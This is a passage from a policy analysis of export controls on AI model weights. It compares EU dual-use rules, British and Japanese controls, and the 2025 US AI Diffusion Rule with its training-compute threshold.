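Article 5 is a separate catch-all for cyber-surveillance items, meaning products "specially designed" for watching people covertly through computer and telecommunications systems, whether by monitoring the data in those systems, taking it out, gathering it or analysing it. It applies when the items may be used in internal repression or in serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. It is wider than the military catch-all in that the destination does not have to be under an embargo.

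A speech network trained to pick out particular people's voices from intercepted telephone calls fits the definition well, because it analyses data from a telecommunications system and has an obvious surveillance purpose. A general language model that a security service uses to summarise intercepted messages does the same kind of harm but probably falls outside the definition, because it was not specially designed for covert surveillance.

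In October 2024 the European Commission (2024) published guidelines on these controls. SIPRI says they mainly clarify when exporters should alert their licensing authority. According to Livingston International's *The EU strengthens oversight of cyber-surveillance exports*, the guidelines cover facial recognition tools, depending on their design. Modern facial recognition relies on trained networks, so the guidelines already apply to one common kind of AI model. They keep the design test, which excludes general models. They are also not binding on exporters, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed points out in *EU Commission publishes new guidelines on scope of catch all controls*.

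Member states and the Commission decide case by case whether the definition applies to unlisted items, in the Surveillance Technology Expert Group. Exporters made 320 applications for listed and unlisted cyber-surveillance items in 2024, and 233 of these were for telecommunications interception systems. Authorities issued 293 licences and 13 refusals. The Commission does not say how many of the products contained AI models, but most of this licensing evidently concerns fairly conventional equipment.

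Article 5 can turn individual decisions into something closer to a list. If all member states agree that essentially identical transactions need a licence, the Commission publishes the details, and member states must consider supporting the item's inclusion in an international regime. This process could apply to a surveillance model but not to a general-purpose one.

### National lists and emergency powers

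Under Article 9, any member state can control an unlisted item for reasons of public security or human rights. It must notify the Commission and the other member states and give precise reasons, but it does not need their approval. This would be the quickest way for a government to create a standing rule controlling weights.

Nineteen states have reported measures under Article 9. Many of these measures only create a legal power to impose controls and do not list any items. The lists that exist mostly contain hardware, along with related software and technology. Lithuania, for example, bans goods with certain customs codes from leaving by road for non-EU countries, a ban that cannot stop a file sent over a network. Finland still has its own controls on high-performance chips and on related computers and technology. According to Global Sanctions, the controlled chips include the graphics processors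 and similar chips used for AI.

The national entry closest to AI models is probably Latvia's, which covers software "developed for intelligence services" and specially designed to covertly extract, destroy or change information in computer systems. It could apply if a company tuned a model to break into networks for a foreign intelligence service. It would not cover a general model that can also write exploits, because such a model is not specially designed for that purpose. The Wassenaar entries on intrusion software exclude general models for the same reason.

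Some European governments can restrict exports of items that are not on a control list. German foreign trade law lets the authorities restrict an individual transaction to avert a danger to the country's essential security interests. Finland can require a licence for an unlisted item if its intended use may significantly endanger public or national security. Either government could probably use these powers to hold up a particular transfer of weights, even one that does not meet Article 4's narrow definition of military end-use. These powers are the nearest European counterpart to the American order of June 2026 against two named models. But they depend on officials hearing about the transfer in time, and no rule specifies in advance which models developers should report.

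If one member state added model weights to its national control list, the other 26 could use Article 10 to require licences for exporting them, which they cannot do now. For example, if France listed certain models and the Commission published the entry, the Swedish authority could require a Swedish developer to get a licence for the same kind of model. It would have to tell the developer that the intended use might threaten public security or human rights. The French list would not bind Swedish exporters automatically, but Sweden would not need to write a list of its own.

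The Commission's July 2026 compilation of national control lists contains lists from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland. According to Global Sanctions, Annex I's general notes and definitions also apply to these lists. The notes exempt anything in the public domain, so an ordinary national entry for weights would not cover open-weight models.

### Sending closed weights to a data centre abroad

Suppose a French company has trained a closed general-purpose model and wants to put a copy in a data centre in the United Arab Emirates to serve customers nearby. It rents the servers, encrypts the copy and gives nobody else access.

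The upload is still an export, because the definition depends on the destination and does not require a foreign recipient. The preamble to the European Union's regulation treats cloud transfers as a special case and says that general or global licences, or common interpretations of the rules, should reduce the paperwork for them. That would make a licence requirement less burdensome, but cloud transfers would still fall within the definition, and the regulation's articles contain no general exemption for encrypted files.

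The French authority is responsible because the company is established in France. It would find no entry for the model in Annex I. Article 4 does not apply, because the United Arab Emirates is not under an arms embargo and a commercial chatbot service has no evident connection with weapons of mass destruction. Article 5 does not apply either, because the company did not design its model for covert surveillance. France's own controls cover certain helicopters, tear gas, quantum technology and equipment for making advanced chips, but not trained models. No other member state has a published entry on trained models that France could use through Article 10. The company can therefore send the file without a licence.

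If, however, French intelligence learned that a weapons programme had arranged to obtain the model from the data centre, the authority could notify the company and require a licence, as long as the notice arrived before the upload. After the upload, the authority could block further copies and updates sent from the EU, but it could not recall the weights already in the Emirates.

Routing the file through a Dutch server would do little to change which authority is responsible while the French company remained the exporter. If its Dutch subsidiary took over the model and decided where to send it, the Dutch authority would be responsible instead. For an exporter based outside the Union, the regulation makes the authority of the member state where the items are located responsible. An American developer that kept a copy of its weights in Ireland would deal with the Irish authority if it wanted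 to send that copy to the Emirates.

If Annex I did list the model, the French company would have to apply for a licence to send the weights to the Emirates, but might not have to for a close partner. A general licence called EU001 already covers most listed items for a small group of countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan. Unless the EU excluded weights from it, a French developer could use a data centre in Virginia if it met the licence's conditions.

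To export to the Emirates, the company could apply for an individual licence, which names one recipient, or a global licence, which can cover a type of item and several countries. Both normally last up to two years. A global licence would suit a developer that updates its models every few weeks, but the developer would normally have to run an internal compliance programme. Global licences accounted for 47 per cent of the value of authorised dual-use trade in 2024.

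The French authority would also have to check whether another member state had refused an essentially identical transaction. If so, it would have to consult that state, but it could still approve the export.

### How the 500 series entered EU law

Under Article 17, the Commission can amend Annex I only "in conformity with" commitments that the member states, and where applicable the EU, have accepted as members of the export control regimes or by ratifying treaties. It therefore cannot add an item just because it considers the item dangerous. For years the Commission used this power to copy what the regimes had agreed, so a Russian veto at Wassenaar also kept an item off Annex I.

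In January 2024 the Commission published a White Paper setting out options for changing this. It proposed adding items that the regimes had not adopted because of delays in their decision-making, creating a senior forum for political coordination, coordinating national lists better, and evaluating the regulation early. The public consultation drew only 23 replies. According to Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list*, the White Paper concerned items that certain members had blocked but others supported, and named Article 17 as a possible way to add them. Using Article 17 would require the EU to take a different view of what counts as a commitment, but not to pass new legislation.

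According to the preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), the member states informed the Commission on 23 May 2025 that they had all accepted further commitments to control additional items, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". Those commitments became the basis for the 500 series. Wassenaar itself had not agreed to the controls, but the Commission considered it enough that its EU members had accepted them in that capacity.

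Article 17 allows this reading because it refers to commitments that states have accepted as members of a regime and contains no explicit requirement that the whole regime must have adopted them. The reading also fits the purpose of a common list, since the alternative was a growing number of national lists.

An exporter could still argue that a promise Wassenaar never adopted is only an agreement among EU governments that uses Wassenaar's name, not a commitment states made as Wassenaar members. Cyprus slightly strengthens the argument because it is in the EU but not in Wassenaar, so it cannot have accepted anything as a member. The word "also" in the preamble may be meant to address this. No court is known to have ruled on the question.

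For now the practice looks settled. *Delegation of power to adopt delegated acts conferred on the Commission* (2026), the European Commission's report on its use of Article 17, presents the additional commitments as an ordinary reason for updating the list. The November 2026 update again relied on such commitments. Neither Parliament nor the Council stopped either update.

Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* describes the 2025 update as a centralisation of powers, intended to keep single member states from facing foreign pressure alone. Its example is the Netherlands, which restricted exports by the chip-machine maker ASML under American pressure. This is only partly convincing. The Hague no longer has to justify a separate Dutch rule for items on the common list, but Dutch officials still decide on ASML's licence applications,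 so Washington and Beijing still have a reason to press them.

### Could weights take the same path?

Article 17 does not exclude any type of item, and the 500 series already includes software and technology. If all member states accepted a commitment to control certain model weights, the Commission could draft an entry, consult national experts and adopt it. The 2025 list came into force less than six months after the member states had notified their commitments, compared with roughly 20 months from a Wassenaar proposal to EU law. The six-month figure leaves out the time the governments needed to agree among themselves.

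That agreement would be the hardest part to secure. Article 17 does not expressly say that every member state must accept a commitment, but in 2025 the Commission relied on the fact that all of them had. If the Commission acted when only 20 had done so, it would impose controls on the other seven based on commitments they had not made, which would invite a legal challenge. In practice, the EU has replaced a veto for each of Wassenaar's 42 members with a veto for each of its own 27. Russia no longer has a say, but a government that hoped to attract AI data centres could still refuse.

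Weights also lack the other items' history of discussion at Wassenaar. If the member states announced a commitment on weights without raising them there, it would be harder to argue that they had accepted the commitment as Wassenaar members. A European government that wanted an entry for weights would do well to submit a proposal at Wassenaar first, even if it expected Russia to block it.

For biological models, a more straightforward option is to work through the Australia Group. The EU is itself a member, and Russia does not belong. If the group agreed on an entry for models that help design dangerous pathogens, the Commission would have a conventional basis for adding it to Annex I.

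None of these options would work in an emergency. The regulation has an urgent procedure, but only for removing destinations from general licences. The Commission removed Russia from them in May 2022 with a regulation published the day after it was adopted. A new entry in Annex I cannot take effect until the two-month objection period ends or both Parliament and the Council say they will not object. If a developer were about to export a dangerous model, the authorities would have to rely on the catch-all controls or on national powers like Germany's.

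### The 2026 evaluation

The EU could also change the regulation. In June 2026 the Commission opened an overall evaluation, which should identify shortcomings and show how the system could respond better to current challenges, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). The Ministry for Foreign Affairs of Finland's *EU opens targeted consultation to evaluate Dual-Use Regulation* adds that the evaluation will consider the burden on legitimate trade, the competitiveness of European industry, and whether the regulation has promoted innovation and international research. Governments that want tighter controls and companies that want fewer could both cite these aims.

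The European Commission's consultation of specialists on the EU Dual-Use Regulation closed on 11 September. Its public consultation closed on 15 October, according to the Irish Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *European Commission public consultation on the EU Dual-Use Regulation*. MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026) reports that the Commission thinks changes may be needed to address emerging security threats. Those threats could include AI models, but the Commission's June announcement did not mention them, and no submission on model weights seems to have attracted public attention.

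Lawmakers could deal with several of the gaps directly. They could state that electronic exports include model weights, whether or not weights count as software or technology. They could extend the definition of military end-use to cover armed forces that run a model on ordinary computers. The most far-reaching change would be to amend Article 17 to let the Commission list an item after a vote of the member states, even without a commitment in an export control regime. Governments that value the regimes would probably resist this, since it would make the EU's list less dependent on international agreement.

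An amendment would need a Commission proposal and the approval of Parliament and the Council. The Council would normally decide by qualified majority, so no single government could block the amendment. But the process could take years. The Commission has until September 2028 to complete the evaluation, and the current regulation, which the Commission proposed in September 2016, was not adopted until May 2021.

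## What do British and Japanese controls cover?

Neither Britain nor Japan is known to include the weights of trained AI models on its export control list, so developers in both countries can usually send a general-purpose model abroad without a licence. But each government can change its list alone, whereas the EU's common list is shared by 27 countries. Both also have powers over unlisted items that the EU's common rules lack. British officials can intervene when an army or police force in an embargoed destination wants an ordinary civilian model. Japan's powers extend to almost any country, embargoed or not, if a transfer may contribute to conventional weapons there.

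### Britain's act, order and lists

The Export Control Act 2002 lets British ministers control exports by order. In *Owning the Code, Losing Control*, the barrister Faizul Azman (2025) explains that these orders can cover goods, software and technology of any description, based on what an item can do or how somebody may use it. Ministers would therefore not need a new act to control model weights.

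Britain's main export control order is the Export Control Order 2008. Schedule 2 is the military list, and Schedule 3 contains controls that Britain has adopted nationally. Most dual-use items are listed instead in Annex I of a 2009 EU regulation, which Britain kept when it left the EU and now calls "assimilated" law. Exporters in Northern Ireland follow the EU's current regulation, according to the UK Government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026). They do so because the Windsor Framework, a post-Brexit agreement with the EU, keeps some EU law in force there.

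This arrangement explains why Britain moved and renumbered some of its controls in December 2025. Britain had introduced controls on quantum computers and other new technologies in April 2024, listing them in Schedule 3 as PL9013 to PL9015. In November 2025 the EU added similar controls to its common list, and these applied directly in Northern Ireland. An exporter in Belfast would then have faced two sets of controls on the same item. The Export Control Joint Unit's *NTE 2025/29* (2025) announced that Britain would avoid this by moving its entries into the assimilated Annex I, where they took 500-series numbers.

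If the EU listed model weights first, a developer in Belfast would need an export licence as soon as the EU entry took effect, but a developer in Manchester would not need one until Britain changed its own list. In 2025, Britain took about a month to update its list after an EU change took effect. If Britain acted first and used Schedule 3, the control would cover the whole United Kingdom from the start.

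### Testing the argument that weights are technology

Azman argues that British law already treats weights as technology, which the Export Control Order defines as "specific information necessary for the development, production or use of goods or software". In Azman's view, weights contain the information needed to use a model or reproduce what it does. Azman concedes that lawyers still debate whether weights are "specific information", but says regulators treat them as embodying technical knowledge when they serve a controlled application. Azman's examples of officials intervening are illustrations rather than reported cases, so they are weak evidence of what regulators do.

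The statutory wording supports part of the argument because it mentions software as well as goods, so it can include what someone needs to use a model's code. The word "specific" is harder to satisfy. Although the file is an exact set of numbers, what a general-purpose model has learned is not specific to anything.

Even if Azman is right, weights need a licence only if a list entry covers the code that uses them, and none covers the code of an ordinary language model. Azman accepts this early in the note and says that most AI models will not currently need a licence. But Azman later tells exporters to consider what a model can now do, which is a much broader test than the one in the lists.

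In one of Azman's illustrations, a research consortium trains a model on public papers about materials, hoping to find alloys for turbines and spacecraft. The model also identifies a structure that could survive the heat of a rocket exhaust. Officials then require a licence before the consortium can share the model with a foreign aerospace company. Under the usual list entries, however, the ability to design such a material would not be enough to require a licence, because the model serves no particular listed item. The consortium might well need a licence to send the recipe for the new material, but probably not to send the model that suggested it.

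Azman's argument about public training data is stronger. The public-domain exemption depends on whether the exported item itself has been published, and a closed-weight developer has not published its weights. If the weights did contain new technical information covered by a list entry, the public origin of the training data would not exempt them, although developers sometimes assume otherwise.

The note also says that a transfer by email, cloud storage, remote access or an API (the interface through which other programs use a model) can be an export. This is convincing when a foreign engineer can open the weights file on a British server, but not when a customer uses an API, because the customer normally receives only the model's answers.

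### Weapons, armies and police

Britain's end-use controls matter more for general-purpose models than its control lists do. The assimilated regulation has a catch-all, much like the EU's, that covers weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses in embargoed destinations. The Export Control Order goes further by requiring a licence when an exporter merely suspects that an unlisted item is meant for a weapon of mass destruction. Only some EU member states apply that rule.

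The order also covers software and technology that someone transfers for such a weapon within the United Kingdom, or that a British person transfers from outside it. A researcher in London who gives a visiting scientist a copy of a model's weights for use in a nerve-agent programme needs a licence, even if the file never leaves the building. A British colleague who sends the file from Singapore for the same programme needs one too.

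According to the UK Government, since 19 May 2022 its military end-use control has extended to unlisted items for use by the military, police or security forces of an embargoed destination, or by anyone acting on their behalf. China has been one of these destinations since then. The government's account contradicts Azman's statement that England, Wales and Scotland have no general military catch-all.

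The British control depends on who will use the item, so it clearly applies when an embargoed country's army runs a language model on office computers to sort intelligence reports. The EU's definition leaves that case unclear. The British control also applies when a police force uses the same model to go through intercepted messages. The technology has so many uses that its user is also easier to identify than its use.

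Exporters can ask the government whether it has concerns about a customer. They made 9,827 such enquiries in 2025, and officials answered 1,085 of them with a letter recommending that the exporter apply for a licence. The service is voluntary, so the government may never learn of a developer that does not ask. Customs officers stopped unlisted items from leaving the country in 77 cases that year, but they cannot do so when a developer sends a file over a network. Inspectors carried out 383 compliance checks, mostly on companies that hold licences, so a developer whose models need no licence is unlikely to be checked.

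Britain has no broad equivalent of a deemed-export rule for foreign staff. The closest is the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which requires students and researchers from many countries to obtain a certificate before they work on certain sensitive subjects at a university. Officials approved 28,370 applications in 2025 and refused 1,343. The scheme screens people by subject before they start, so it would not stop an approved researcher from later opening a weights file. It also operates through universities rather than private laboratories.

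### What the British review concluded

In 2023 and 2024 the government examined whether its controls were keeping pace with emerging technologies. It merged this work with a review of the military end-use control and finished both in the summer of 2025. According to the annual report that ministers presented to Parliament in July 2026, the National Security Council agreed that the system was "agile and effective at managing risks" from these technologies. The Council also wanted closer cooperation between departments in assessing emerging technologies, more coordination with other countries, and better guidance for the exporters most affected by the military end-use control.

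The published conclusions mention no particular technology, so it is unclear whether officials considered model weights. The government was also assessing its own system, and the evidence it used is not public. The military end-use control does support the word "agile", since officials can apply it to a product that nobody had thought of when they wrote the rule, but they must hear about the transfer before it happens. The review ended about a year before the American order of June 2026 against two named models.

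### Japan's separate rules for goods and technology

Japan's controls rest on the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949. Article 48 covers goods, and a cabinet order called the Export Trade Control Order lists them. Article 25 covers technology, which the Foreign Exchange Order lists. A ministerial ordinance gives the detailed specifications for both. Model weights would come under the technology rules even if carried abroad on a disk, because the Foreign Exchange Order also covers storage media that contain listed technology.

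Programs are on the technology list too. In its standing notice on technology transfers, as amended in September 2024, METI, the trade ministry, defines a program much as Wassenaar does, but counts programs as one form of technical data, alongside drawings, formulae, models and manuals. Whether weights are software or technology therefore matters less in Japan, because the same order and the same article of the act govern both.

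It still matters which entry applies. METI defines technology as information needed to design, make or use goods, and does not mention software as the British definition does. Weights that only help to run code are not obviously information about goods. A developer would find it easier to treat them as part of the program. METI's paperwork requirements for licence applications give this slight support, because they include with a program the data normally needed to run it. That describes weights very well, but it concerns the forms and not the scope of the controls.

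METI also defines a "specially designed" program, a term that Wassenaar leaves undefined, as the minimum software that a particular device needs to perform its original functions. The software must be in machine code, and it must require changes or additions before a different, incompatible device can perform the same functions. This definition fits the firmware of a machine tool. A neural network that recognises submarines could fail it if the network runs unchanged on ordinary processors, and a weights file is not machine code in any case.

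Other entries are worded more loosely. An older commentary on the intrusion-software controls by the trade association JMC quotes an entry for programs "designed or modified" to create, operate or deliver such software. JMC says the matching entry for equipment does not cover ordinary computers and servers, because nobody designed or modified them for that purpose. The same reasoning would leave out a general-purpose model that can write exploits. METI does not appear to have published guidance specifically on trained models (学習済みモデル), so exporters have to work from these general definitions.

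### Storing a model abroad and selling access to it

If Japan ever listed model weights, METI's rules on cloud services would in principle still let an AI developer store them on a rented server abroad without a licence. The act controls transactions in which one party provides technology to another, and a company that rents storage for its own use is not providing its files to anyone. But METI treats the arrangement as a transfer if the company knows when it signs the contract that the cloud provider can view, obtain or use the files. It does the same if the company finds out later and leaves the files there longer than it needs to delete them.

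METI regards a company as providing a program when it lets customers use that program over the internet, even if they never download it. A Japanese developer could therefore place a listed model in a foreign data centre without a licence, but might need one before letting the first foreign customer use it. A ministerial ordinance exempts some programs. American officials take the opposite view of penetration-testing software that foreign customers use remotely. If Japan wanted to control copies of a model but not ordinary use of it, it would have to word the entry carefully or add an exemption.

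Open-weight models would stay free of controls in Japan, as elsewhere. METI exempts technology that is already public, programs whose source code is public, and transfers that make technology public. The exemption does not apply if someone publishes technology in order to provide it to a particular person, so a company could not avoid a licence requirement by briefly posting a model online for its one intended customer to download.

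### Foreign influence inside Japan

Until 2022, Japan mostly treated transfers between residents as domestic, and a foreigner becomes a resident after six months in the country or on starting work at an office there. Since 1 May 2022, METI has treated the release of listed technology to some residents as an export. METI's *「みなし輸出」管理の明確化に関する Q&A* (2021) confirms that this applies only to individuals, not to companies. There are three groups:

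- people who work under the direction of a foreign company or government, or owe it a duty of care;
- people who receive major benefits from a foreign government, such as money worth at least a quarter of their annual income;
- people who act in Japan on a foreign government's instructions or at its request.

None of these groups is defined by nationality. A Japanese engineer with a large grant from a foreign government is covered, while a foreign engineer who works only for a Japanese laboratory may not be. If an engineer works for both a Japanese subsidiary and the foreign parent that owns at least half of it, the contract with the parent does not count. For its own staff, an employer generally meets its duty of care over the first two groups by collecting a signed declaration and asking people to report changes. This takes little work, but it relies on people disclosing their foreign ties,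 and the third group includes people with strong reasons to hide them.

CISTEC (2025), a trade-control information centre that speaks for Japanese exporters, has long objected to dividing people into residents and non-residents, a distinction that comes from currency controls. A Japanese engineer who takes a job abroad, or leaves for two years or more, becomes a non-resident and can generally share know-how there without the act applying. This gap matters more for skill in training models than for the weights themselves, because transfers out of Japan need a licence whether or not the sender is a resident.

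### The catch-all revision of October 2025

Japanese exporters have long had to apply for a licence when they learn of a worrying use involving weapons of mass destruction. For conventional weapons, exporters to destinations not under a United Nations arms embargo needed a licence only if METI had notified them. Two companies could therefore sell similar products to the same customer, but only the one METI had notified would have to apply. Some companies avoided consulting METI for fear of prompting a notice.

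The revision came into force on 9 October 2025. It requires exporters to assess for themselves whether they need a licence for ordinary destinations, but only for specified items. Under the outline that METI's advisory committee published in April 2024, an exporter of a specified item must apply for a licence if it knows that the customer will use the item for conventional weapons. If the customer makes weapons but denies that the item is for them, the exporter checks the deal against a published list of warning signs, such as a buyer who refuses installation or training, and applies only if one matches. In its comments on the draft, CISTEC (2025) broadly accepted this design and asked for a clearer definition of a weapon.

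METI's own power to send notices is wider, covering nearly all unlisted items, and more useful for model weights. Since October it has also covered exports to a group of trusted countries that Japan previously exempted from the catch-all, so officials can stop goods or technology from being diverted through an ally. The committee wanted METI to use this only as a last resort.

METI sends the exporter a written notice when it judges that an item may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or to the development, production or use of conventional weapons (METI, 2025). The exporter then needs a licence, which METI grants only if the concern has gone away. For a developer about to send weights to a foreign drone manufacturer, a notice would probably amount to a refusal.

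### Reporting some transfers in advance

A notice is useful only if METI knows about the transfer in time, so in December 2024 Japan introduced a reporting scheme, which METI calls a public-private dialogue. METI designates certain technologies in which Japan is strong and other countries have an interest. A company must report to METI before it signs a contract to transfer one of them in a way that would let a foreign partner manufacture the product. Officials then tell the company what they know about the partner and discuss safeguards. If they still have concerns, they can send a notice that requires the company to get a licence.

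The scheme was designed for factories. CISTEC gives building a plant overseas as a typical case, and a METI Q&A covers topics such as multilayer ceramic capacitors, quality inspection and production specifications. Handing over model weights is like transferring a production line in that the recipient can carry on without the supplier. But the scheme would need a new category for weights, because transferring them doesn't require anyone to build anything. METI would also have to decide whether each new version of a model required a new report.

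CISTEC (2024) complained that the regulations contained only pieces of the scheme, so companies had to read METI's explanatory slides to see how the pieces fitted together. That would be a particular problem for AI developers, many of whom have never dealt with export controls.

### METI's case for moving faster, and industry's reply

These reforms follow from an argument, first made by METI's committee in 2021 and developed in its 2024 interim report, that control based on the international regimes alone is too slow and inflexible. Consensus is difficult to reach, and the committee also thinks that Wassenaar's founders were concerned with terrorists and states without an arms industry, which would need to buy finished weapons or strategic goods. A state with its own industrial base can develop immature or fairly ordinary civilian technology for military use. Lists that control only items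 above a high performance threshold will miss such technology.

Model weights are a good example of what worries the committee, though it does not discuss them, because a state with capable engineers can fine-tune a mediocre general model for its own purposes. The committee lists AI, semiconductors, biotechnology and space among the technologies that governments now consider important for security.

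It does not conclude that Japan should act alone. The committee proposes four ways of working with others, all of them meant to supplement the regimes:

- adopt controls with like-minded members once technical discussions in a regime have matured, even if politics prevents consensus;
- act sooner with the few countries that have the same technology, if the danger is urgent;
- coordinate licensing decisions and share information about refusals;
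- work with countries outside the regimes, such as Singapore, Malaysia and the Philippines.

The second proposal suits model weights best. Few countries have frontier developers, and the first proposal requires mature technical discussions that no regime is known to have held. Japan had already controlled advanced chipmaking equipment in 2023 to supplement Wassenaar, taking other countries' actions into account.

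Industry agrees that the regimes no longer work properly, but in its June 2025 paper CISTEC blames Japan itself for much of the delay. Every addition to the export lists requires a cabinet order, which the government's legal bureau must review. CISTEC says this makes Japan constantly later than the United States and the EU in applying what the regimes have agreed. But under the same act, ministries can change the lists for imports, payments and capital transactions by notice. CISTEC also cites a law on inspecting ships bound for North Korea. The government moved that law's list of weapons from a cabinet order to a notice because it needed to respond quickly to international agreements.

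CISTEC's second complaint is that allies do not publish the agreements behind their newer controls. The regimes publish their lists, so companies can check whether Japan has copied an entry faithfully. But no one can prove that a small difference in the Japanese wording of a newer control has put a Japanese company at a disadvantage. CISTEC also argues that officials and companies put too much effort into classifying items and too little into asking who will use them. It speaks for companies that would like less paperwork, but the case of AI models supports this argument, because knowing that a file contains a general-purpose language model reveals almost nothing about the danger of a particular sale.

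### Who could act soonest

Both governments could stop a single transfer much faster than they could write a rule for all developers.

| | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Quickest way to stop one transfer | Tell the exporter that it needs a licence | Send a written METI notice |
| Grounds for doing so | Weapons of mass destruction anywhere; military, police or security users in embargoed destinations | Weapons of mass destruction or conventional weapons; for trusted countries, a risk of diversion |
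| Advance warning | Voluntary enquiries from exporters | Compulsory reports, if METI designated the technology |
| Route to a standing rule | A new entry in Schedule 3 | A cabinet order amending the technology list |
| Recent pace | Announced in November 2025, in force in December | Consultation opened on 31 January 2025, in force on 28 May |

The comparison of these dates is biased towards Britain, which appears faster at making a standing rule. The British changes of December 2025 mostly renumbered existing controls and followed a text that the EU had just adopted, but an entry for weights would need a new definition. The Japanese figure, just under four months, comes from a routine update to the lists, as CISTEC and METI describe it. It includes a month of public consultation but not any earlier drafting or legal review.

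Japan could add model weights to its reporting scheme faster than to its control list, because METI designates technologies for the scheme by ministerial notice, without a cabinet order. METI opened consultation on the whole scheme in September 2024 and had it running by December, so adding one technology should take no longer. Officials would then learn of planned transfers of weights and could send a notice when one worried them. Britain has no comparable duty to report.

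The grounds for acting also differ. If a company in a country under no embargo wanted a model to help it design artillery, METI could send a notice, but Britain's military end-use control would not apply. Britain might still be able to use the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets the government block foreign parties from acquiring sensitive assets, including software and algorithms. Azman describes how ministers used it in 2022 to stop the University of Manchester from licensing imaging technology to a Chinese company. If the police force of an embargoed country wanted the model to sort reports, Britain would have the clearer power, because sorting reports has little to do with developing, making or using weapons.

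Neither the investment act nor a METI notice would do much to stop a developer from copying its own weights to servers it rented abroad. Nobody would have acquired anything, as the British act requires, or provided technology to another party, as the Japanese controls require. METI could intervene once the developer gave another party access, but the weights would already be abroad.

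## How did the United States come to control model weights by itself?

In January 2025 the United States added the weights of the most advanced closed models to its export control list, which no other government is known to have done. BIS wrote the entry without a multilateral agreement, told its staff in May 2025 not to enforce it, and deleted it in November 2026. Congress had set out a different process in the 2018 law that gives BIS its powers, in which the United States would control a new technology and soon afterwards propose adding it to the regimes' common lists.

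### What Congress asked for in 2018

President Trump signed the Export Control Reform Act on 13 August 2018. Section 1758 of the act requires government departments to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that existing controls don't cover. They must invite public comment and consider how far other countries have developed a technology, whether a control would hold back American research, and how much it would slow the technology's spread. BIS then writes a control, which must at least require a licence for countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo.

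The same section requires the State Department to propose each identified technology to the relevant regime. If the regime has not listed it after three years, officials may decide whether national security justifies continuing the control unilaterally. Congress therefore expected some controls to begin unilaterally, but to be reviewed before they stayed that way. Congress also declared in the act's statement of policy that multilateral controls are the most effective and that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad are generally less effective.

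In November 2018, BIS asked for comments on 14 categories of emerging technology. One was AI and machine learning, with 11 examples including neural networks, computer vision, natural language processing and AI chips. Nobody was yet thinking about a separate control on weights, and OpenAI's GPT-2 was still three months away. Taken literally, the category covered much of what a university computer science department does, and many companies and universities asked BIS to make it far narrower. BIS never turned the category into a general control on AI.

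### A first attempt with satellite images

BIS did adopt one narrow control on AI software. From 6 January 2020, exporters needed a licence to send certain programs for analysing geospatial imagery, such as satellite pictures, to any country except Canada. A program was covered only if it had four features:

- a graphical interface in which the user marks objects of interest, such as vehicles or houses;
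- a step that evens out the scale, colour and rotation of the marked examples;
- training of a deep convolutional neural network, a type suited to images, on those examples;
- use of the trained network to find similar objects by matching their rotational patterns.

A program that did all this from a command line, with no graphical interface, was outside the control. So was a general image-recognition model.

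The entry's number, 0D521, belongs to a temporary series for items that BIS wants to control before it has a permanent entry for them. A listing lasts one year. BIS can extend it twice, a year at a time, but only if the US government has proposed a matching control to the relevant regime. BIS extended 0D521 in January 2021 and January 2022, so the United States had evidently submitted a proposal to Wassenaar.

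The timing was poor because Wassenaar held only one plenary during the control's three years, in December 2022. The list members adopted there has no entry for the software. The control reached its normal limit in January 2023. Unless the head of BIS made a special finding to extend the control, the software then returned to the residual class of items that rarely need a licence, and BIS does not seem to have given it a permanent entry. Still, Congress had intended roughly this sequence, in which the government acted alone for a limited time, asked its partners to join, and had to justify continuing without them.

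By then BIS was concentrating on hardware. In October 2022 it began restricting exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and it widened these controls in 2023 and 2024. It then moved to restrict chip exports worldwide and to add controls on the models trained on those chips.

### Which models the 2025 entry covered

BIS introduced the control on weights in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It published the rule on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of any AI model trained with at least 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) operations.

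BIS included a method for counting training operations. In a simple network, each parameter takes part in about six operations for every piece of training data: two when the network produces an output and four when the training program works out how to adjust the parameter. The total is therefore about 6 × N × D, for N parameters and D pieces of data. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, comes to 1.02 × 10^26 operations, which puts it just inside the entry. With half as many parameters and the same data, it would be well outside. Later training counts towards the total, but collecting and selecting the data does not.

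Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which passes on some of the large model's ability at much lower cost. If more than 10 per cent of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single model, BIS required the developer to add the operations used to generate that data to the model's total. If the generating model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. Suppose a company used 9 × 10^25 operations to train a large closed model and 3 × 10^25 to train a smaller one, mostly on the large model's unpublished outputs. Neither figure reaches the threshold, but the smaller model's total is at least 1.2 × 10^26, so the entry covers it.

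Published weights were exempt, whatever their size. A closed model made by further training an open one was also exempt, as long as the extra training stayed within a limit. BIS's explanation gives this limit as 2 × 10^25 operations, but the legally binding entry sets it at 2.5 × 10^25. A company could therefore adapt a large open model for its own business and keep the result private without coming under the control.

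A further note exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open model. A closed model qualified if it was trained with fewer operations than the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open model on a broad set of benchmarks. This threshold could rise when somebody released a stronger open model, but BIS specified that better training methods should not lower it. Exporters could rely on official guidance, if there was any, or ask BIS to classify their model.

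Wassenaar's members would have to agree on new text to raise a threshold, but the American one would have moved by itself. A developer anywhere in the world could have raised it by publishing a sufficiently capable model. The drawback was that exporters needed somebody to work out the current number, and two American agencies, the AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, would have had to keep doing so. (Whether training operations are a good measure in the first place is a separate matter.)

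### Who would have needed a licence

The licence requirement applied to every destination, including allies. Officials would refuse a licence by default if the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters outside these 19 places: the United States, Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan.

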